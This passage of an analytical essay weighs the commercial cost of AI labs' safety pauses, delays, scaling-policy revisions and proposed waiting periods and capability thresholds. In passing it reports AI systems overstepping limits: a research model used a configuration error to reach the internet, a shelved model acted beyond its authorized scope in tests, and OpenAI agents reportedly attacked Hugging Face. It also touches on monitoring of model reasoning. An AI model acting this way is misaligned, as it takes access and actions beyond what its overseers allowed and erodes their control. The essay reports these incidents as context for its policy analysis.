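OpenAI's customers, however, didn't leave in visible numbers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company launched Astra within a month of announcing the pause, and that people used the model so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is turning customers away loses little revenue in the short run by releasing its next model later. But OpenAI paused work on future models, so any loss would come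 later.

The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* confirms that training resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had also resumed "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. So its researchers had apparently been unable to use their best models during the pause. A day of such a pause probably slows progress more than a day of withholding a finished model that the staff can still use.

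Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". They made this claim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30 essay that calls for shared safety standards. They may well be right, but the claim also supports their case for rules that would bind their rivals.

OpenAI's pause doesn't explain why it fell behind Anthropic after the pause began. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into the pause, and thezvi soon considered it clearly the best model available. Anthropic must have finished the model before the pause, and OpenAI wouldn't have produced a competitor in two days. The eleven lost days of training could affect only later models.

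### A withheld model that customers might not have wanted

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

This is both a safety problem and a product defect, because a business that asks an agent to tidy up one database doesn't want it to change three others. OpenAI might therefore have shelved the model even if it cared only about sales. A delay counts as a cost of safety only if the developer holds back something that customers would have been glad to buy. Mythos fits that description fairly well, but GPT-6.1 Astra may not.

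The commercial effect is equally unclear. thezvi expected Opus 5.5 to remain the best model at least until OpenAI released version 6.2, so OpenAI's decision to shelve 6.1 may have kept Anthropic's model ahead for longer. Shelving 6.1 may also have spared OpenAI an expensive accident, or let its staff start on the next version sooner.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced its latest delay on November 30, in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it did so to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security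 projects. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead if its closest rival were three months behind, and about an eighth of its lead over a Chinese developer a year behind.

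Anthropic's delay is a better test of voluntary caution than OpenAI's pauses because no incident prompted it. OpenAI had security problems that it would have needed to fix even if it had no rivals and no interest in long-term safety. But Anthropic's delay also has a competitive benefit, since stolen weights would let a competitor catch up without paying for the training. Mathur reports that Anthropic is also moving research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. A company that cared only about keeping its lead might do some of the same work.

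Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on October 26, that it had postponed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property. The prospectus warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The warning is part of about 94 pages of risk factors, in which a company lists whatever might go wrong. It shows that Anthropic and its lawyers thought these setbacks were possible, but it doesn't give their size.

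Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic treats speed as much more important. Its central business plan, as thezvi reads it, is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If that is true, a six-week delay could matter more in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

### Skeptics and the share price

Tech Trenches, which says it has been hearing warnings like Anthropic's since 2019, doubts that the six-week delay set Anthropic back. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead. The post does accept that the schedule changed somehow, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

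Its other objection is that Anthropic kept releasing products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, ten days before its shares started trading. These releases are a good reason to expect no loss of customers in 2026, but they are little evidence about 2027, when the postponed model would have reached the market.

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16 percent lower at any given time, or $2.6 billion lower in a quarter like the third of 2026. This is a rough upper limit on the later loss. The true figure should be smaller, because much of the growth comes from existing models and new customers. A later start can also let the company use newer methods, which might recover some of the time.

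Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches concludes that the market didn't see the six weeks as a cost, but notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the end of that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. The prospectus had also disclosed most of the delay five weeks earlier, so investors had little new to react to. The rise is therefore very weak evidence of how investors value caution.

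### How the delays compare with the speed of progress

How much capability developers lose through these delays depends on the doubling time, which Anthropic puts at about four months. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, could reliably do tasks that take a person four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours.

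The table gives a rival's capability relative to the delayed developer's, assuming the two start equal and the delay stops all of the developer's progress.

| Delay | Length | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 1.06 times | 1.3 times |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 1.08 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's next model | 6 weeks | 1.27 times | 2.6 times |
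| Mythos | 4 months | 2 times | 16 times |

At today's speed, OpenAI's pauses would put it behind a rival by less than a tenth of the rival's capability, and customers might not notice. Anthropic's six-week delay would give a rival about a quarter more capability, which could matter on difficult tasks. None of these delays would put a large company out of business. If capability doubled every month, a six-week delay would do more damage than the four-month Mythos delay would at today's speed.

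The figures overstate the losses, since none of the delays stopped everything. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training in August, and Anthropic spent part of its six weeks on work that should also help later models. The Mythos figure applies only to what the public could buy, since Anthropic itself had the model.

### Leads that don't last anyway

The leading model changes so often that a company can easily lose first place without pausing. On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks, only slightly longer than Anthropic's delay.

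If a leading model always has an even chance of staying first for another seven weeks, however long it has already led, it has an 86 percent chance of still being first after 11 days, 55 percent after six weeks and 18 percent after four months. So if a company withholds its next model for four months and loses the lead, it would probably have lost the lead anyway. These figures slightly understate a company's chance of keeping the lead, because the model that replaces its leading model is sometimes its own.

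Anthropic seems to have had the second chance that quick turnover offers. thezvi wrote that it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and expected it to recover in the fourth because of Opus 5.5. Its revenue still grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, so one bad quarter didn't drive customers or investors away for good. This supports the argument that quick turnover protects developers who fall behind, as long as they get another chance to catch up.

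### Why these cases can't measure the penalty

This record contains only six cases from two companies, so even a real penalty for delay would be hard to detect. Suppose a six-week delay reduced a leader's chance of still being first from 55 to 45 percent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 400 such delays, and as many comparable periods without a delay, to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A penalty would be no easier to detect in revenue, which grows by 45 percent in one quarter and 75 percent or more in another for reasons that have little to do with safety.

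There is also no unaffected company to serve as a comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals, and both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. When two rivals both slow down, neither loses much ground to the other, so their experience can't show what would have happened to one if the other had kept going.

Caution may also bring benefits that hide what a company loses by it. Rodriguez expects the best researchers to go to companies that don't hold back. But in a November essay quoted by thezvi, Amodei claims that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became interested in those practices after losing candidates over them. thezvi suspects that some candidates just say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei's essay also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our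 commercial lead". Both claims could be true, and a company's results would then show only the net effect.

The most serious problem is that companies choose when to pause. Anthropic held Mythos back when it believed it was several months ahead. By the middle of 2026 it had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford to wait for revenue. OpenAI paused when it had more demand than it could serve. A developer with no lead, little money and customers ready to leave would probably suffer much more from the same six-week pause, and so would be less likely to pause.

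## Safety commitments changed before any market penalty

A short takeoff does little to prevent anticipation, in which managers drop a safety practice before losing any customers. Nobody can observe managers' expectations directly, but AI companies publish some of their safety rules, with dates and sometimes reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made parts of their rules depend on what rivals do.

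### Anthropic's old pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which dates back to September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

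Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations for the industry. Its promises to delay now depend on its competitive position:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
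|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
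| It is level with or behind a less careful competitor | Nothing specific |

Anthropic doesn't say how long a "significant lead" is. Suppose the company is four months ahead, needs five months of safety work, and considers a lead of less than a month insignificant. Its promise then covers three months of delay, and it may go ahead with two months of safety work unfinished. This is close to the race model in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

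Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of these promises applies.

The promise to spend a lead on safety also takes effect late. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. So the promise applies only once AI is speeding up its own development, which is when a few months' lead may be most valuable. The July revision clarified that AI's help isn't enough if overall progress stays constant or slows. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding alone would not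 trigger the promise under Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already create. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, have to approve.

Anthropic explains the new policy as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

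The company's annualized revenue more than tripled between March and July 2025, while the old pledge was in force. Revenue doesn't measure market share, but this growth makes lost sales an unlikely reason for changing it.

Anthropic began its four-month hold on Mythos in the same month that it dropped the pledge, so dropping it didn't immediately make the company careless. A company can weaken its written promises long before it weakens its precautions, or without ever weakening them. The new wording therefore shows what Anthropic feared, but it doesn't show that the company did less safety work.

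### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under an exception in the April 2025 update, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

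OpenAI can use this exception only after a rival has actually released a system, so a manager's fear isn't sufficient. But one careless release is enough, even if OpenAI hasn't lost any customers. In a market with several developers, the least careful one could therefore give OpenAI grounds to change its rules within days.

It is unclear whether OpenAI would still use the exception. On September 14, 2026, Altman wrote that frameworks like this one had served their purpose but focused on the release of finished models. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI now also prepares "safety cases", explicit arguments that a system is safe enough, before major reinforcement learning runs. Altman added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That statement is hard to reconcile with loosening a requirement because a competitor has been reckless, although he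 didn't rule out every adjustment.

### Competition, changed views or politics?

Companies may also weaken pledges for reasons other than competition. Anthropic had relaxed parts of its policy before, for stated reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent testing over the quality of the tests. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, expected companies to revise such commitments often because the commitments were early attempts based on little experience.

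Version 3.0 mainly reflects a change in Anthropic's view of what one company's pause could achieve, which depends on what rivals would do. A changed view of the danger doesn't explain the new version very well. If Anthropic had come to think advanced AI was safer, it could have relaxed its recommendations for everyone. Instead, it kept its recommendations for the industry demanding and stopped promising to follow them if rivals didn't.

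The old rules were also getting closer to requiring more of Anthropic. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this conclusion was becoming harder to reach with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required a detailed argument about the model's risks, but would not have triggered an automatic pause. Still, a promise to stop doesn't constrain a developer while its models are weak, so it is first seriously tested when they approach the threshold.

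There is less evidence of political pressure. Anthropic doesn't give it as a reason, and its policy recommends outside oversight of every frontier developer, possibly through national regulation. Politics may have mattered indirectly, since a company has less reason to restrict itself if it expects no law to restrict its rivals. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei recalls a 2025 attempt to bar American states from regulating AI, with no federal law to replace their rules.

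People also dispute whether the old pledge ever meant that Anthropic would stop alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that the policy had always allowed revision if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. The writer accepts that people could easily think the promise was unconditional, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. In the comments, one reader argued that such commitments were partly meant to lead to regulation. Another thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as having an unstated exception for when rivals don't delay.

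Expected competition seems the best of the three explanations, but it depends heavily on Anthropic's own account. Citing a "collective action problem" also sounds better than citing fear of losing sales, and either motive could have led to the same policy.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy and four revisions in less than five months, between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Most of the revisions were small, but they show that Anthropic can change the policy within weeks. Even a six-month takeoff would leave enough time to rewrite a safety policy several times.

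### Stricter promises in autumn 2026

Companies' expectations about each other can also make them more careful. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, which called for extreme caution and expressed hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. According to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Altman told his staff within days that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs, but that some labs might refuse.

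In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Altman publicly agreed that the industry should slow its pace. According to the Indian Express, Amodei estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

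Some of these ideas became company policy. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. By the end of November, it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and postponed its next model by at least six weeks.

Competition had not obviously weakened since February, so it can't fully explain these changes. Amodei said his position had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. AI companies were also under pressure from employees. More than 1,000 people at the major companies had signed a petition in July calling for a way to slow development, and several safety staff had resigned.

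The public agreement between Altman and Amodei may have helped by giving each company some reason to trust the other, but both still wanted more than trust. In June, Anthropic had said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part, as Scientific American reported.

### What a waiting period does to a lead

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before doing research on making future models more capable with any new model that advances the frontier. Safety research is exempt from the wait. He also asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows a self-reinforcing process.

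During the wait, researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research f times as fast, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/f) days.

The table uses 75 days, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, and two invented values of f.

| | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost if the new model makes research 20 percent faster | 2 days | 12 or 13 days |
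| Time lost if it doubles the speed | 7 days | 37 or 38 days |
| Most steps of self-improvement that fit into a three-month lead | 6 | 1 |

The last row shows how many times in three months a model can help build its successor, which then helps build the next. Without a wait, a sufficiently fast takeoff could fit dozens of such steps into a three-month lead. With a 75-day wait, the follower would still be three months late but only about one step behind, so the delay would do much less damage. A 14-day wait would help far less, because the follower would be about six steps behind, which is a 64-fold gap if each step doubled capability.

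A mandatory wait would also give developers time to test. Suppose a safe developer tests a new model for three months before letting it do research, while its rivals would otherwise use theirs immediately. A 90-day rule would make the rivals wait about as long as the tests take, so the safe developer would lose almost no time to them. Under a 60-day rule, it would lose one month instead of three.

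Amodei describes the wait as a limit on using a model to improve future models, so a rival could still sell its new model to customers while a safe developer tests its own. The wait might also encourage developers to build fewer models and make each one a bigger improvement, which would weaken the limit.

### What shared thresholds would change

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a different proposal on November 22. He wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until they can understand and monitor their models better. They might first have to replace current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

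He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, called a token. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln p,

so a lower number means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent, but doesn't know which ones. He isn't proposing that range as the limit.

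A threshold could help a slower developer more than a waiting period would. If the leader has to stop at the limit for at least three months, a developer three months behind catches up completely. The first company to solve the monitoring problem might then be the first allowed past the limit, so safety research would help a company win the race instead of setting it back. But if the agreement required companies to share the solution, no company would gain or lose much by working on it.

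However, perplexity describes only the first stage of training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable. Companies also use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki accepts that other measurements are needed, but there is no agreement yet on which ones to use.

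OpenAI's November 30 essay supports the same approach. The company complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It argues that shared standards would keep cautious labs from being at a competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

### If one rival stays out

None of these proposals binds anyone who refuses to join, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay didn't announce an agreement between companies. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and one developer follows a 75-day wait while its closest rival doesn't. A three-month lead would disappear after two or three models. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last for 13 models. This may be why Anthropic adopted the short wait on its own but wants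 a law before it accepts the long one.

A commitment to stop at a threshold is more fragile than a waiting period. A waiting period sets developers back by a limited amount each time, but developers that stop at a threshold have to stay there until they meet the safety requirement, which could take years. Even one rival that continues might gain an unlimited lead.

Google could be such a rival. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. These releases don't prove that Google would refuse a common limit, though, and Google could obey Amodei's waiting period without delaying any releases.

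Chinese developers are harder to include, since an American law wouldn't cover them. On the same assumptions as before, if only American companies observed a 75-day wait, they would lose a six-month lead over China in about five models. Amodei opposes slowing down alone if Chinese labs can keep advancing. He wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, so that the United States has a larger lead to use for safety. thezvi thinks the existing lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that the danger of China pushing ahead is manageable.

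Even companies that join might cheat. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The distinction is hard to draw even for an honest company, because a better way to find a model's mistakes can also make the next model more capable. Evaluators inside the company could check how it uses a new model, but thezvi says they haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

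The companies asking for limits may benefit from them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argues that large labs can afford many lawyers and would write the rules to keep others out. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, manton (2026) points out that a pause by competitors is convenient for a company already bringing in billions of dollars.

That second point is strong, because a company with products keeps earning money during a pause, while a company without any has only expenses. But the effect on newcomers depends on the rule. Reporting requirements cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's rule does, would slow the leader and let a company behind it use its new models immediately. A newcomer with enough money to keep training would then find it easier to catch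 up.
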